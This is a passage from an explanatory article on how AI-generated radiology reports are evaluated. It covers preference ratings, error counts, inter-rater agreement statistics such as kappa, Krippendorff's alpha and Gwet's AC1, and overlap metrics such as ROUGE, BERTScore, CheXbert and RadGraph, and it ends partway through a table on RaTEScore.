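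Tanno and colleagues write in their abstract that at least one of the two radiologists preferred the generated report in over 60% of cases. Their results section shows that this figure includes cases in which the radiologist rated the reports equal. The figure also requires only one favourable vote out of two, so if each rater independently finds the generated report at least as good as the original with probability p, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − p)².

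For the American cases, raters judged the generated report equal to or better than the original in 43% of ratings. With p = 0.43, the formula gives 1 − 0.57², or about 68%. Generated reports can therefore be rated worse in most individual comparisons and still be rated equal or better by at least one rater in two thirds of cases. By the same rule, the original reports would score higher, at least 1 − 0.43², or about 82%. Even two raters who each picked one of the three answers at random would rate the generated report equal or better at least once in 1 − (1/3)², or 89%, of cases.

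Reporting where both raters agreed is more informative. For abnormal X-rays from the United States, both preferred the original report in 38% of cases. For normal X-rays from India, both found the generated report at least as good in 77%. These results suggest that Flamingo-CXR handled routine normal images well and had more trouble with sick patients in American intensive care, a difference that the combined figure of 60% obscures.

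### Correcting reports and counting the errors

Radiologists from the same group also corrected reports one at a time, again without knowing who or what had written them. They highlighted each passage they disagreed with and wrote a replacement. They recorded whether the problem was the finding itself, its location or its severity, and whether the error was clinically significant.

In the abnormal American cases, raters found an average of 0.29 clinically significant errors per generated report and 0.10 per original report. In the abnormal Indian cases, the averages were 0.09 and 0.11, so the model did slightly better than the radiologists who wrote the original reports. The raters' corrections also show the types of error. Including minor errors, the generated reports on abnormal American cases averaged 0.41 errors each, of which 0.27 were wrong findings, 0.08 wrong locations and 0.06 wrong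 severities. A developer can act on this breakdown more easily than on the fact that raters preferred another report.

Tanno and colleagues then inserted the corrections into the generated reports and had other radiologists compare the result with the originals. Among the Indian reports that had needed a correction, the share that at least one rater found equal or better rose from 63% to 80%, and in the American cases it rose from 54% to 66%. The corrected reports did not do better partly because some corrections read badly. For instance, a rater might replace an entire sentence with the word "Cardiomegaly".

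This correction task was better suited to catching false statements than omissions. Its list of reasons had no entry for a missing finding, and raters could only highlight sentences that were in the report. A rater could mark a sentence that denied a real effusion, but not a report's failure to mention the effusion.

*Closing the Performance Gap Between AI and Radiologists in Chest X-Ray Reporting* (Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025), the Mayo Clinic study described earlier, counted omissions separately from sentence errors. An omission was a whole sentence missing from the report, and a sentence error was a mistake that the rater could fix by changing an existing sentence. Nine radiologists took part, and the reports covered 600 X-ray examinations.

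| Measure | Original reports | Generated reports |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences without an error | 97.7% | 97.4% |
| Reports with a sentence error | 11.0% | 12.3% |
| Reports with an omission | 8.0% | 12.7% |
| Reports with a critical error | 3.0% | 4.6% |
| Reports that need no change | 84.5% | 79.4% |

The model does clearly worse than the radiologists when errors are counted per report, and omissions account for most of the difference. The two are almost level when errors are counted per sentence, but that count leaves out omissions. The model's rate of critical errors is about 50% higher than the radiologists', a statistically significant difference, although Sharma and colleagues describe the rates as comparable. The counts per report matter more because clinicians act on whole reports.

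### How the question changes the winner

MedGemma did much better on one question than on another about the same reports. In *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues (2026) had experts compare its reports with the originals from MIMIC-CXR, the American collection Tanno and colleagues also used. The experts rated the generated report equal or superior for 68% of normal X-rays and 49% of abnormal ones, but they expected 81% of the generated reports to lead to the same clinical decisions as the originals or to better ones. For Med-Gemini, a larger and older Google model, that share was 73%.

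Reports can pass the question about decisions more easily, because a report can be worse than another without changing what the doctor does. This question may also be closer to what matters for the patient. But the experts did not expect an equal or better decision for the remaining 19% of MedGemma's reports, which is a lot for a tool that might draft hundreds of reports a day. The 49% figure for abnormal X-rays also includes ties as well as wins.

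Which text raters prefer can also depend on the reader they have in mind. Magni, Pavan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model–based simplification of breast imaging reports*, gave ChatGPT-4 ten reports on mammograms and breast ultrasounds and asked it to simplify each one in 50 words. Twenty physicians, half of them breast radiologists, compared the results with the radiologists' original texts. They preferred the radiologist's text in 74% of 200 evaluations, but judged the AI text better for patients in 81%.

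These answers are compatible because the radiologists had written for other doctors and ChatGPT-4 had not. In at least 110 of the 200 evaluations (148 + 162 − 200), the same physician must have preferred the radiologist's text and thought the AI text better for patients. An evaluator who asked only which text was better would have rejected a simplified report for being unlike the original, even though simplifying it was meant to make it different.

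The physicians knew which text came from the AI, which may have influenced their ratings. The 314 patients did not know, and they preferred the AI text in 63.3% of 2,965 evaluations. They rated its comprehensibility at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 68.1% of cases, compared with 40.4% for the radiologists' texts. But patients cannot tell whether a clear description of a mammogram is accurate. The physicians rated the AI texts as "correct" or "highly correct" in only 72% of evaluations and as potentially misleading in 10.5%.

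*Can AI write reports like a radiologist?* (Zanardo, Albano and colleagues, 2026) describes a blinded study of reports on MRI scans of the lower back, 104 written by radiologists and 21 by ChatGPT-4o. A radiologist and two residents graded six qualities from 1 to 5, including the completeness of the findings and the accuracy of the conclusions. All three gave the radiologists' reports higher grades on everything except the description of the imaging technique, where they gave both kinds of report very low grades. A general practitioner and an orthopaedic surgeon graded only how easy the reports were to understand, and they also preferred the radiologists' reports.

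This seems at odds with another result of the study, that nobody found a clinically false statement in the generated reports. But the raters saw no images and judged "accuracy" by whether a report was coherent and detailed, so their grades mostly reflect style. A well-written report that described the wrong disc could have received a 5.

The comparison was also uneven because ChatGPT-4o wrote its reports from clinical scenarios that the researchers had invented, while the radiologists described real patients. Part of the difference may therefore come from the cases. The blinding did not fully work either, since one of the residents recognised 14 of the 21 generated reports and never mistook a radiologist's report for a generated one.

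### Grading reports A, B and C

Suppose that a rater grades the three example reports from 1 to 5 on each criterion, and that a CT has shown that there is no nodule. These would be plausible grades:

| Report | Completeness | Correctness | Conciseness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct, in other words) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |
| B (fluid on the wrong side) | 4 | 1 | 4 | 3.0 |
| C (additional nodule) | 5 | 2 | 4 | 3.7 |

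Report A contains the only finding that matters for this patient. B and C each lose a point on conciseness because they mention the harmless calcification. B also loses a point on completeness because it gives the condition and the amount but not the correct side. It scores 1 on correctness because its most important statement is false and dangerous.

B's average of 3.0 is in the middle of the scale. Another report might leave out the amount of fluid, exaggerate the calcification and list several normal structures, and get a 3 for each criterion. Its average would be the same as B's, but a clinician could use it without much danger. Good grades for completeness and conciseness raise B's average even though they cannot make up for reporting the wrong side.

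Averaging over many reports causes the same problem. Suppose one model makes an error like B's in 1 of every 20 reports. Those reports get a 1 for correctness and the rest get a 5, so its mean is (19 × 5 + 1) / 20 = 4.8. A second model makes a trivial mistake in 1 of every 5 reports. Those get a 4 and the rest get a 5, so its mean is (4 × 5 + 4) / 5 = 4.8 as well. Evaluators should therefore report the three criteria separately, along with the share of reports that contain a clinically significant error, which here is 5% for the first model and zero for the second.

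The grades also depend on the reference standard. If the CT does show a nodule, C's correctness rises to 5, and A's completeness falls to perhaps 2 because report A leaves out a possible cancer. C then has the higher average, although neither text has changed.

Raters who count errors need a rule for cases like B. One rater may record a single location error, while another records two errors, a false effusion on the left and a missed one on the right. A separate category for wrong locations, like the one in GREEN, helps raters avoid counting the same mistake twice.

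### Which format to use

Paired comparisons work well for choosing between two systems. A rater may see that one of two good reports is better even if both would get a 4 on a scale, and the rater's strictness matters less because the rater applies the same standard to both. But the result is only relative, so a model that beats a poor one may still be unsafe. Evaluators should publish wins, ties and losses separately.

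Absolute grades are more practical when there are many systems. With six sources of reports, as in Seoul, a rater gives six grades per patient, whereas comparing every pair of sources would take 6 × 5 / 2 = 15 decisions. Grades work best when each has a concrete meaning, because raters have less room to be generous with "A clinician could use this without changes" than with "agree".

Counting errors by type and severity is better for judging safety, because it shows how often a report could harm a patient and in what way. It is slow, since the rater must check every sentence and look for findings the report leaves out. Long reports have more room for errors, so the evaluator should also ask whether each report as a whole is safe to use.

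Correction suits drafting tools particularly well because it resembles the radiologist's job. It also produces a text that a second radiologist can check. Raters should give a reason and a severity for each change, as Tanno and colleagues required, so that the evaluator can separate errors from matters of taste. When a model has simplified reports for patients, the evaluator needs patients to judge whether the text is clear and clinicians to judge whether it is true.

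## Running the panel and measuring agreement between raters

A model's grades can differ between evaluations that ask raters the same questions, because the grades also depend on which cases and raters are chosen and on what the raters can guess about each report's source. The grades are hard to interpret without knowing how much the raters agree, and the usual measures of agreement can mislead.

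### Choosing the cases and the raters

A random sample of a hospital's examinations shows how well a model would do there, but it may contain too few difficult cases to reveal how the model fails. In the Mayo Clinic study, Sharma and colleagues therefore used two sets of 300 examinations. One had the mix of catheters and tubes they expected in clinical use, and the other had extra cases with rare devices and unusual positions. Both the radiologists and the model did worse on the second set.

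The error rate from an enriched sample needs reweighting to estimate the rate in daily practice. For example, if a model makes a clinically significant error in 2% of normal cases and 10% of abnormal ones, a sample with equal numbers of each gives an error rate of 6%. In a clinic where 80% of patients are normal, the rate would be 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6%. If the evaluator publishes the two rates separately, any hospital can calculate the rate for its own mix of patients.

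The sample must include enough normal and abnormal cases. In *TransXplainRRG* (Mondal, Pham and colleagues, 2026), a radiologist reviewed 100 chest X-ray reports from the model, and only five of the cases were normal. The model got all five right, but a model that wrongly reported an abnormality in a third of normal cases would still have a 13% chance, or (2/3)⁵, of getting all five right.

The radiologists who wrote the original reports know the local style and the kind of patient, but they may recognise their own sentences and favour them. Independent radiologists avoid this bias because they wrote none of the reports. Referring doctors act on the report, so they can best judge whether it is useful, but they are less able to judge whether it is correct. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (Geijer, Båth and Wessman, 2025) suggests including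 raters with different amounts of experience, because a panel of experts represents only other experts.

### Training, blinding and repeat ratings

Training should include practice. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, compared an LLM with three radiologists at finding errors in report text. They taught the radiologists the error categories with examples, then had them practice on five reports that were excluded from the analysis. With a trial like this, the evaluator can see where raters interpret the instructions differently and rewrite those instructions before the actual rating begins.

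Raters should not know who or what wrote each report, but removing the names is often not enough. Zanardo and colleagues put their lumbar spine reports into one template, shuffled them and asked the five raters to guess the source of each. The raters were right 66% to 94% of the time. These figures are hard to interpret because radiologists wrote 104 of the 125 reports, so a rater who always guessed "radiologist" would have scored 83%. Counting the two kinds of report separately is more informative. The orthopaedic surgeon identified 19 of the 21 generated reports and wrongly suspected 25 of the 104 human ones, so the blinding mostly failed for this rater. One resident also suspected 25 of the human reports but identified only 3 of the generated ones, which is worse than guessing.

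Other evaluators can copy this check with little effort. It seems best to ask for the guess after the grades, so that raters do not look for signs of AI while grading. Putting all reports in the same template removes clues such as headings and bullet points, but not length, which revealed some of the models in Seoul. Trimming long reports would change what the raters are supposed to grade.

Each rater should see the reports in a different random order. Otherwise one model's reports may always come last, when raters are tired, or always follow an especially good report. Measuring agreement also requires giving some cases to more than one rater. Sharma and colleagues gave every report to three radiologists. Giving most cases to one rater and a random subset to two requires fewer ratings.

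Finally, some raters should grade the same reports again after an interval. Wang and colleagues had their three radiologists rate an LLM's explanations of errors in 300 reports, then repeat the ratings for 90 of those reports about four months later, in a new order. They measured consistency with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), roughly the share of the variation in grades that comes from real differences between the items. The ICC was above 0.89, both between radiologists and between each radiologist's two attempts.

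Readers of images can be less consistent. In *Diagnostic accuracy and reliability of susceptibility map-weighted imaging*, a study of brain scans, three radiologists reread 50 scans and changed between 2% and 19% of their assessments. If raters often disagree with their own earlier grades, some of their disagreement with each other must be noise rather than a difference of opinion.

### The oncology impression study

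Phadke, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of AI-generated radiology impressions*, had three groups of raters assess the same cases. The cases were 200 CT reports from Moffitt Cancer Center in Florida, 50 by each of four abdominal radiologists, written when the center used no AI tool for writing impressions. Each report had three impressions. The first was the radiologist's original. The second came from a custom model that Rad AI, a company that sells impression software, had trained on two to five years of each radiologist's reports. The third came from GPT-4.1, a general-purpose OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken. Both models received the findings, the reason for the scan and the imaging protocol.

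Ten clinicians rated the impressions without knowing their source. The four original radiologists each rated their own 50 cases, at least six months after the last scan. Three independent radiologists and three oncologists each rated 80 cases, so each of these two groups rated all 200 cases, 40 of them twice.

Radiologists graded completeness, correctness and conciseness from 1 to 3, and oncologists graded clarity and clinical utility. Everyone also rated possible harm and picked a favourite. The table gives mean grades. It also gives the numbers of favourites, calculated from the differences in preference that Phadke and colleagues report.

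| | Original | Custom model | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length in words | 41 | 34 | 75 |
| Completeness (independent radiologists) | 2.73 | 2.66 | 2.91 |
| Correctness (independent radiologists) | 2.80 | 2.85 | 2.88 |
| Conciseness (independent radiologists) | 2.72 | 2.80 | 1.36 |
| Clarity (oncologists) | 2.79 | 2.76 | 2.92 |
| Clinical utility (oncologists) | 2.68 | 2.68 | 2.69 |
| Favourite of original radiologists | 105 | 87 | 8 |
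| Favourite of independent radiologists | 102 | 105 | 33 |
| Favourite of oncologists | 73 | 86 | 81 |

Radiologists found GPT-4.1's impressions slightly more complete but far less concise, and rarely chose them. The oncologists, who order the scans, found its longer impressions a little clearer but no more useful, and had no significant preference. A panel of only radiologists would have rejected a style that the oncologists did not object to.

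The original radiologists chose their own impressions somewhat more often than the custom model's, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07). All groups rated the likelihood and extent of harm as low for every source.

Several authors work for Rad AI, and the comparison with GPT-4.1 was uneven. The custom model had learned the habits of the four radiologists whose cases it summarised, while GPT-4.1 had a detailed prompt but no examples. A different prompt might have produced shorter summaries, so the finding that GPT-4.1's were too long for radiologists applies to this prompt and is weaker evidence of what general-purpose models can do. The cases also came from a single cancer centre.

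Phadke and colleagues did not train the raters, because they wanted to capture how clinicians judge impressions in real life. They measured agreement on the 40 shared cases with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance-level agreement.

| Rated by | Question | Alpha | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent radiologists | Conciseness | 0.67 | 0.54 to 0.76 |
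| Independent radiologists | Completeness | 0.30 | 0.09 to 0.50 |
| Independent radiologists | Correctness | 0.03 | −0.10 to 0.16 |
| Independent radiologists | Favourite | 0.03 | −0.17 to 0.23 |
| Oncologists | Favourite | 0.29 | 0.05 to 0.50 |
| Oncologists | Clarity | 0.05 | −0.12 to 0.23 |
| Oncologists | Clinical utility | −0.09 | −0.20 to 0.01 |

An alpha of 0.03 for correctness may mean that radiologists cannot agree on which impressions contain mistakes, but that depends on how such statistics account for chance agreement.

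### How kappa, alpha and AC1 correct for chance

Suppose two raters each accept or reject the same 100 reports.

| | Rater 2 accepts | Rater 2 rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 accepts | 90 | 5 |
| Rater 1 rejects | 5 | 0 |

Two raters who agree on 90 of 100 reports have a raw agreement of 90%. But two raters who accepted nearly every report without reading it would also agree most of the time. The three common statistics are meant to remove this chance agreement, and they differ in how they estimate it.

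Cohen's kappa is (pₐ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₐ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if each rater accepted reports at random at their own overall rate. Here each rater accepts 95% of reports, so by chance both would accept a report in 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025 of cases and both would reject it in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, which makes pₑ = 0.905. The observed agreement is 0.90, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05, which means the raters agree slightly less often than expected by chance.

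Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected if all the grades were shuffled together. The raters disagree on 10% of the reports. Their 200 grades consist of 190 acceptances and 10 rejections, so two grades drawn at random would differ 2 × 190 × 10 / (200 × 199), or 9.5%, of the time. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.10 / 0.0955, again about −0.05. Cohen's kappa is for two raters, while alpha also works with more raters, missing grades and ordered scales. On an ordered scale, it can treat a 1 against a 3 as a worse disagreement than a 2 against a 3.

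Gwet's AC1 has the same formula as kappa but a different pₑ. With two categories, pₑ is 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of acceptances. This value never exceeds 0.5 and shrinks as the grades become more lopsided. Here it is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095, so AC1 is (0.90 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095), or about 0.89.

The same grades give −0.05 or 0.89, depending on the coefficient. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) met this problem in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, where three raters classified 57 clinical trials. Observed agreement on whether a trial had randomised individuals or communities was 84%, but kappa was 0.04 and AC1 was 0.88. They call the low kappa a paradox and suggest that it may always be appropriate to use AC1.

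That advice seems too strong. In the worked example, the raters rejected ten reports between them but never the same one. If the panel is meant to find bad reports, it has failed, and kappa reflects that failure but AC1 does not. If the panel is meant to estimate how often a second rater would confirm a grade, the answer is 90%, which can't be read from kappa. An evaluator can show both results by reporting agreement separately for each grade. Agreement is 2 × 90 / (95 + 95), or 95%, for acceptances and 0 / (5 + 5), or zero, for rejections.

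Wang and colleagues reported their results this way for two senior radiologists who checked 95,582 reports for errors in the text. Each radiologist flagged roughly 5% of the reports, the same skew as in the example, but their kappa was 0.78 because they mostly flagged the same ones. Agreement was 98.9% on reports without errors and 79.4% on reports with them. Skew lets a small number of disagreements lower kappa, but it does not lower kappa by itself.

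Kappa is undefined when both raters use the same single rating for every item. Mondal and colleagues asked two radiologists whether shortened versions of 100 reports were safe, and both said yes every time. Chance agreement is then 1, and the formula divides zero by zero.

Verbal labels add little to an agreement value. On the widely used Landis and Koch scale, values from 0.41 to 0.60 are "moderate" and values from 0.61 to 0.80 are "substantial". According to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, Landis and Koch acknowledged that these limits were arbitrary. Phadke and colleagues count anything below 0.67 as poor, so they would rate 0.65 as poor, although it is "substantial" on the Landis and Koch scale. Geijer and colleagues say that the labels are not appropriate for AC1, and that even kappa values from different studies are only broadly comparable.

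### Does skew explain the 0.03?

The correctness grades in the oncology study were skewed. The independent radiologists' average across the three sources was 2.84 out of 3, so at least 84% of their grades were a 3. If we assume for simplicity that 85% were a 3 and the rest a 2, agreement by chance would be 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745, and an alpha of 0.03 would correspond to an observed agreement of about 75%. The radiologists probably gave the same grade to most impressions.

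However, the grades are still a poor way to find errors. Under the same assumption, when one radiologist marked an impression down, the other also did so about 18% of the time, barely above the 15% rate for all impressions. Even the upper end of alpha's confidence interval, 0.16, is low. Completeness had nearly as many top grades, with an average of 2.77, but its alpha was higher, at 0.30. Skew explains how alpha can be tiny when raters often agree, but it doesn't explain why the radiologists marked down different impressions.

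The 0.67 for conciseness also calls for caution, because it may mainly reflect a difference in length between models. GPT-4.1's impressions were much longer than the others, and any two radiologists would notice this. Kapoor, Garg and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem in *Expert-rated accuracy and safety of patient-facing dental radiology responses*, where they measured agreement on answers from three chatbots together. They warn that their high figures mainly reflect differences between the chatbots and do not show that raters can distinguish between answers from the same chatbot.

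The size of this effect can be estimated from the means and standard deviations that Phadke and colleagues report. Differences between the three sources account for about 65% of the variance in the conciseness grades. If alpha was calculated across all three sources together, as the single figure for each question suggests, two raters who agreed only that GPT-4.1 was wordy would reach an alpha of about 0.65. The three sources had almost the same average for correctness, so differences between them could not raise that alpha in the same way.

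The opposite happened with the radiologists' favourites. As a group they clearly avoided GPT-4.1, but alpha was 0.03. Alpha corrects for chance agreement, which already includes a dislike that both raters apply to every case. The remaining choice was mostly between the original and the custom model, and the raters did not agree on it. Raters can therefore have a strong and consistent preference about sources even when alpha is low.

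Phadke and colleagues think that the low agreement reflects legitimate differences in judgement and taste, and that forcing a consensus may hide them. This is plausible for favourites and clinical utility. Half of the raters' comments were about the level of detail, on which clinicians can reasonably differ. It is less convincing for correctness, because an impression that gives the wrong side is wrong whatever the reader's taste. Untrained raters may also have understood "correctness" differently. For example, some may have counted a missing recommendation as an error of correctness, and others only as one of completeness. Training only half of a panel would help to separate these explanations. Repeating the ratings months later would also help, because a genuine difference in taste should persist.

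### Concrete tasks and overall judgements

Raters tend to agree better when they can point to the words that are wrong. In *RadCLARE*, Pan, Lou and colleagues (2025) had two radiologists check the text of 1,000 Chinese reports for mistakes such as misspellings, confusion of left and right, and wrong units. Their kappa for spotting errors was 0.77. When both found an error, they nearly always agreed on its type, with an AC1 of 0.94.

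Mondal and colleagues had two radiologists sort 100 generated reports by risk to the patient: immediate (such as from a missed pneumothorax), long-term (such as from a missed enlarged heart), both, or none. The radiologists agreed on 55 reports, with a kappa of 0.30. Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit when the two ratings are close, was 0.45.

These studies differ in more than the task. Most of the errors in Pan and colleagues' reports were spelling mistakes, which raters can find without the image and easily agree on. But other studies show the same pattern. Sharma and colleagues' radiologists gave each report an overall score from 1 (critical error) to 3 (acceptable). Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how similarly several raters rank the same items, was 0.44. Huang and colleagues had four raters review reports from live care and found a W of 0.37 for chest X-rays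 and 0.41 for other X-rays, even though all the raters gave the same grade in 61% of cases.

The hard part is often deciding how much an error matters. *RadMatch* (2026) describes a program that pairs the findings in two reports and grades the differences. Radiologists confirmed 98.5% of its pairings, but kept only 75 of the 100 errors it had graded as clinically significant. This is another reason to record severity separately, so that disagreement about it does not affect the error count.

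### When to settle disagreements

When raters disagree on a question that has a right answer, such as whether the fluid is on the left, the evaluator should adjudicate by having the raters or another expert settle the disagreement. Otherwise, one rater's mistake enters the results. In Pan and colleagues' study, two radiologists resolved their differences by discussion, and a third with 26 years of experience then checked all 1,000 reports for anything both had missed.

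Adjudicating only the flagged cases can lower an error rate but never raise it. In the Mayo study, the three most senior radiologists reviewed every case that at least one rater had called critical, and decided by majority. The share of reports with a critical error fell from 4.6% to 3.1% for the model and from 3.0% to 1.2% for the original reports. The gap barely changed in percentage points, but the model's rate went from about one and a half times that of the original reports to about two and a half times.

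Geijer and colleagues note that a more experienced rater may sway a less experienced one during discussion, so a consensus can be one person's opinion. Raters should record their grades independently before the discussion, and the evaluator should publish the agreement between those grades, as Wang and colleagues did.

Raters can agree and still be wrong. In Kapoor and colleagues' study, three dental radiologists were almost unanimous about accuracy (ICC 0.98) and gave nearly all the answers from two of the chatbots, Gemini and Copilot, 4 out of 5. But the researchers later checked the answers against current guidelines and found outdated or unqualified advice on lead aprons or thyroid collars in 12 of Gemini's 20 answers and 11 of Copilot's.

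Disagreement is worth keeping when the question is about preference, usefulness or an ambiguous image. In the Mayo study, one generated report placed the tip of a catheter in a vein near the armpit. One radiologist thought it was in the next vein along and called the error critical. Another accepted the position but wanted a note that the X-ray had cut off the edge of the lung, and the third changed nothing. Under a majority vote, the report would count as having no critical errors. A hospital can see from the three separate answers that one in three of its radiologists might object. In the oncology study, merging the radiologists and oncologists into one group would have hidden the main result, that they want different things.

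### Allowing for strict raters and hard cases

Even well-trained raters differ in strictness, and this can distort a comparison when they do not all grade the same reports. Suppose a strict rater gives every report a 3 and a lenient one gives every report a 4. If the strict rater grades 80 reports from model A and 20 from model B, and the lenient rater grades 20 from A and 80 from B, A averages 3.2 and B averages 3.8, although neither rater saw any difference between them.

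A mixed-effects model corrects for this. It treats each grade as the sum of an average for the source, an adjustment for the rater's strictness, an adjustment for the difficulty of the case, and a remainder. The source is a fixed effect, because the evaluator wants to know about those particular sources. Raters and cases are random effects, meaning the model treats them as samples from all the radiologists and patients the evaluator might have chosen. In the example, the model would attribute the whole difference to the raters.

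Differences in examiners' strictness can have a large effect on scores. *Evaluating Large Language Model–Based Automated Scoring*, a study of medical students who interviewed a simulated patient, fitted a model of this kind to the examiners' scores. The variance between examiners was 3.05 and the remaining variance was 5.29, so strictness accounted for 37% of the variation not otherwise explained by the model (3.05 / (3.05 + 5.29)).

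With variances like these, adding raters helps much more than adding cases. If three raters split 300 reports from one source evenly, the variance of the average grade is 3.05 / 3 + 5.29 / 300, which gives a standard error of about 1.0 point. If ten raters split them evenly, the variance is 3.05 / 10 + 5.29 / 300, and the standard error falls to about 0.6. When the same raters grade both sources equally often, their strictness cancels out of the comparison, but a rater's preference for one source does not. Phadke and colleagues concede that even their very low p-values may reflect the personal preferences of a few raters.

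These models need grades that vary. Kapoor and colleagues considered one, but the estimates were unstable because all 60 accuracy grades for ChatGPT were a 5 and most grades for the other chatbots were a 4. They instead averaged the three raters' grades for each answer and compared the chatbots across the 20 questions. Averaging avoids counting three opinions about one answer as three independent results, but it cannot show whether other radiologists would have graded the answers the same way.

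## Scoring by overlap with a reference: words, labels and entities

Panels of radiologists are too slow and expensive to grade every new version of a model, so developers often use a program that compares each generated report with the reference report. The simplest programs count shared words. Others compare the meanings of words, or extract the findings from both reports and compare those. All of them treat the reference as correct, even when it is wrong.

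### Shared words: BLEU and ROUGE

ROUGE-1 counts the single words that two texts have in common. Precision is the fraction of the generated report's words that also occur in the reference, and recall is the fraction of the reference's words that also occur in the generated report. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only when both are high. ROUGE-L instead uses the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them.

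BLEU comes from machine translation and measures precision. It counts matching sequences of one, two or more words, lets each sequence in the reference match only once, and takes the geometric mean of the precision at each length (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019, *BERTScore*). A brevity penalty lowers the score of very short texts. BLEU-2 uses only single words and pairs of words.

The reference in the earlier example has eight words: moderate, right, pleural, effusion, aortic, calcification, no, pneumothorax. If we ignore capitals and punctuation, the three generated reports score as follows.

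| Report | Words | Shared words | Precision | Recall | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | BLEU-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct, in other words) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0 |
| B (fluid on the wrong side) | 8 | 7 | 7/8 | 7/8 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.79 |
| C (additional nodule) | 16 | 8 | 8/16 | 8/8 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.48 |

The dangerous report scores highest on all three metrics, and the correct paraphrase scores lowest. Report A has a ROUGE-L of only 1/8 because the three words it shares with the reference appear in reverse order. Its BLEU-2 is zero because it shares no pair of neighbouring words. Report B shares five of its seven pairs, so its BLEU-2 is √(7/8 × 5/7), or 0.79.

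Leaving out the word "no" would lower the score even less than naming the wrong side. A report that copied the reference but wrote "Pneumothorax" instead of "No pneumothorax" would have a precision of 7/7 and a recall of 7/8, for a ROUGE-1 of 0.93. A clinician who believed the report might put a chest tube in a patient who didn't need one.

### Similar words: BERTScore

BERTScore gives partial credit for words with related meanings. A language model called BERT turns each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers called an embedding, which depends on the surrounding words too. BERTScore compares embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. To calculate recall, it matches each word in the reference to the most similar word in the generated report and averages the similarities. To calculate precision, it matches each word in the generated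 report to the reference in the same way.

This should help report A, since "fluid" can match "effusion". But words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar embeddings, and "left" and "right" occur in almost identical contexts, so report B's score probably drops very little. Zhang and colleagues offer an optional weighting that gives rare words more influence, but it is unlikely to help here because "left" and "right" are common in radiology reports.

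BERTScores are also hard to interpret because in practice they fall within a narrow range. Zhang and colleagues subtract a baseline b, the average score of randomly paired sentences, and divide the result by 1 − b. If b is 0.85, a raw score of 0.94 becomes (0.94 − 0.85) / 0.15 = 0.6. Rescaling doesn't change how reports rank, but rescaled scores can't be compared with raw ones.

### Extracted labels: CheXbert

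Smit, Jain and colleagues (2020) trained CheXbert, a model that reduces a chest X-ray report to 14 labels. Twelve are for abnormalities such as pleural effusion, one is for medical devices and one is for "no finding". The model marks every label except "no finding" as positive, negative, uncertain or not mentioned. An evaluator uses it to label the generated and reference reports, then calculates F1 from the labels, usually over a whole test set.

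If the labeller makes no mistakes, the example's reference has one positive label, pleural effusion. Reports A and B have only that positive label too, so each scores 1. Report C also has a positive label for a lung lesion, which gives a precision of 1/2, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. The paraphrase no longer loses marks, but neither does the report with the wrong side, because CheXbert has no label for side or size.

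According to Tran and colleagues, some researchers use only five of the labels: atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), an enlarged heart, consolidation, oedema and pleural effusion. Report C also scores 1 on this version, called F1-5. Because pneumothorax isn't one of the five labels, a model could miss every case of it without lowering its F1-5 score.

The labeller CheXbert also makes mistakes. Smit and colleagues measured its average F1 at 0.798 against a radiologist's labels, close to a second radiologist's 0.805. Its F1 was 0.92 for pleural effusion but only 0.66 for lung lesions. Bai and colleagues found that CheXbert's performance varied on their data, and built another labeller with the language model DeepSeek.

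### Entities and relations: RadGraph F1 and RaTEScore

RadGraph keeps more of the report. Jain, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *RadGraph*, had radiologists mark up 500 chest X-ray reports and trained a model to do the same. The model tags words as anatomy or observations, and marks each observation as present, uncertain or absent. It then links these entities with three relations: one entity modifies another, an observation is located at a body part, or one observation suggests another. RadGraph F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for matching entities and one for matching relations (*Vision-language models for medical report generation and visual question answering*).

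Tagged by hand, the reference in the example has seven entities (every word except "no") and four relations: "moderate" modifies "effusion", "right" modifies "pleural", the effusion is located at "pleural", and the calcification is located at "aortic". Report B matches six of the seven entities and three of the four relations, so it scores (6/7 + 3/4) / 2, or 0.80. Report A scores about 0.42 at best, because "fluid" does not match "effusion" and the relations involving "effusion" do not match either. A different annotator might tag some words differently, but B would still score well above A.

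RadGraph's model finds entities well, with an F1 of 0.94 on reports from Boston and 0.91 on reports from Stanford, but is less accurate on relations, with 0.82 and 0.73. *Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity* concludes that even a perfectly faithful report would score well below 1, which is true of a paraphrase but not of an exact copy of the reference. A copy scores 1 because the model makes the same mistakes on both texts. The same paper puts typical RadGraph F1 scores of current systems at roughly 0.15 to 0.49 and notes that no validated threshold exists.

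Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2024) designed *RaTEScore* to handle synonyms. Their program extracts entities from the generated and reference reports and labels each as anatomy, an abnormality, a disease, or an abnormality or disease that the report rules out. It matches each entity with the most similar one in the other report by comparing embeddings from a medical language model. If the two have different types, as when one report finds an effusion and the other rules it out, the program lowers their similarity score. Learned weights make abnormalities count for more than normal findings. The final score is the harmonic mean of the results from matching in each direction.

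To test this, Zhao and colleagues had the language model Mixtral rewrite 847 reports twice, once to keep the meaning using synonyms and once to reverse it. They then counted how often each score was higher for the synonym version.

| Score | Same meaning scored higher |
|---|---|
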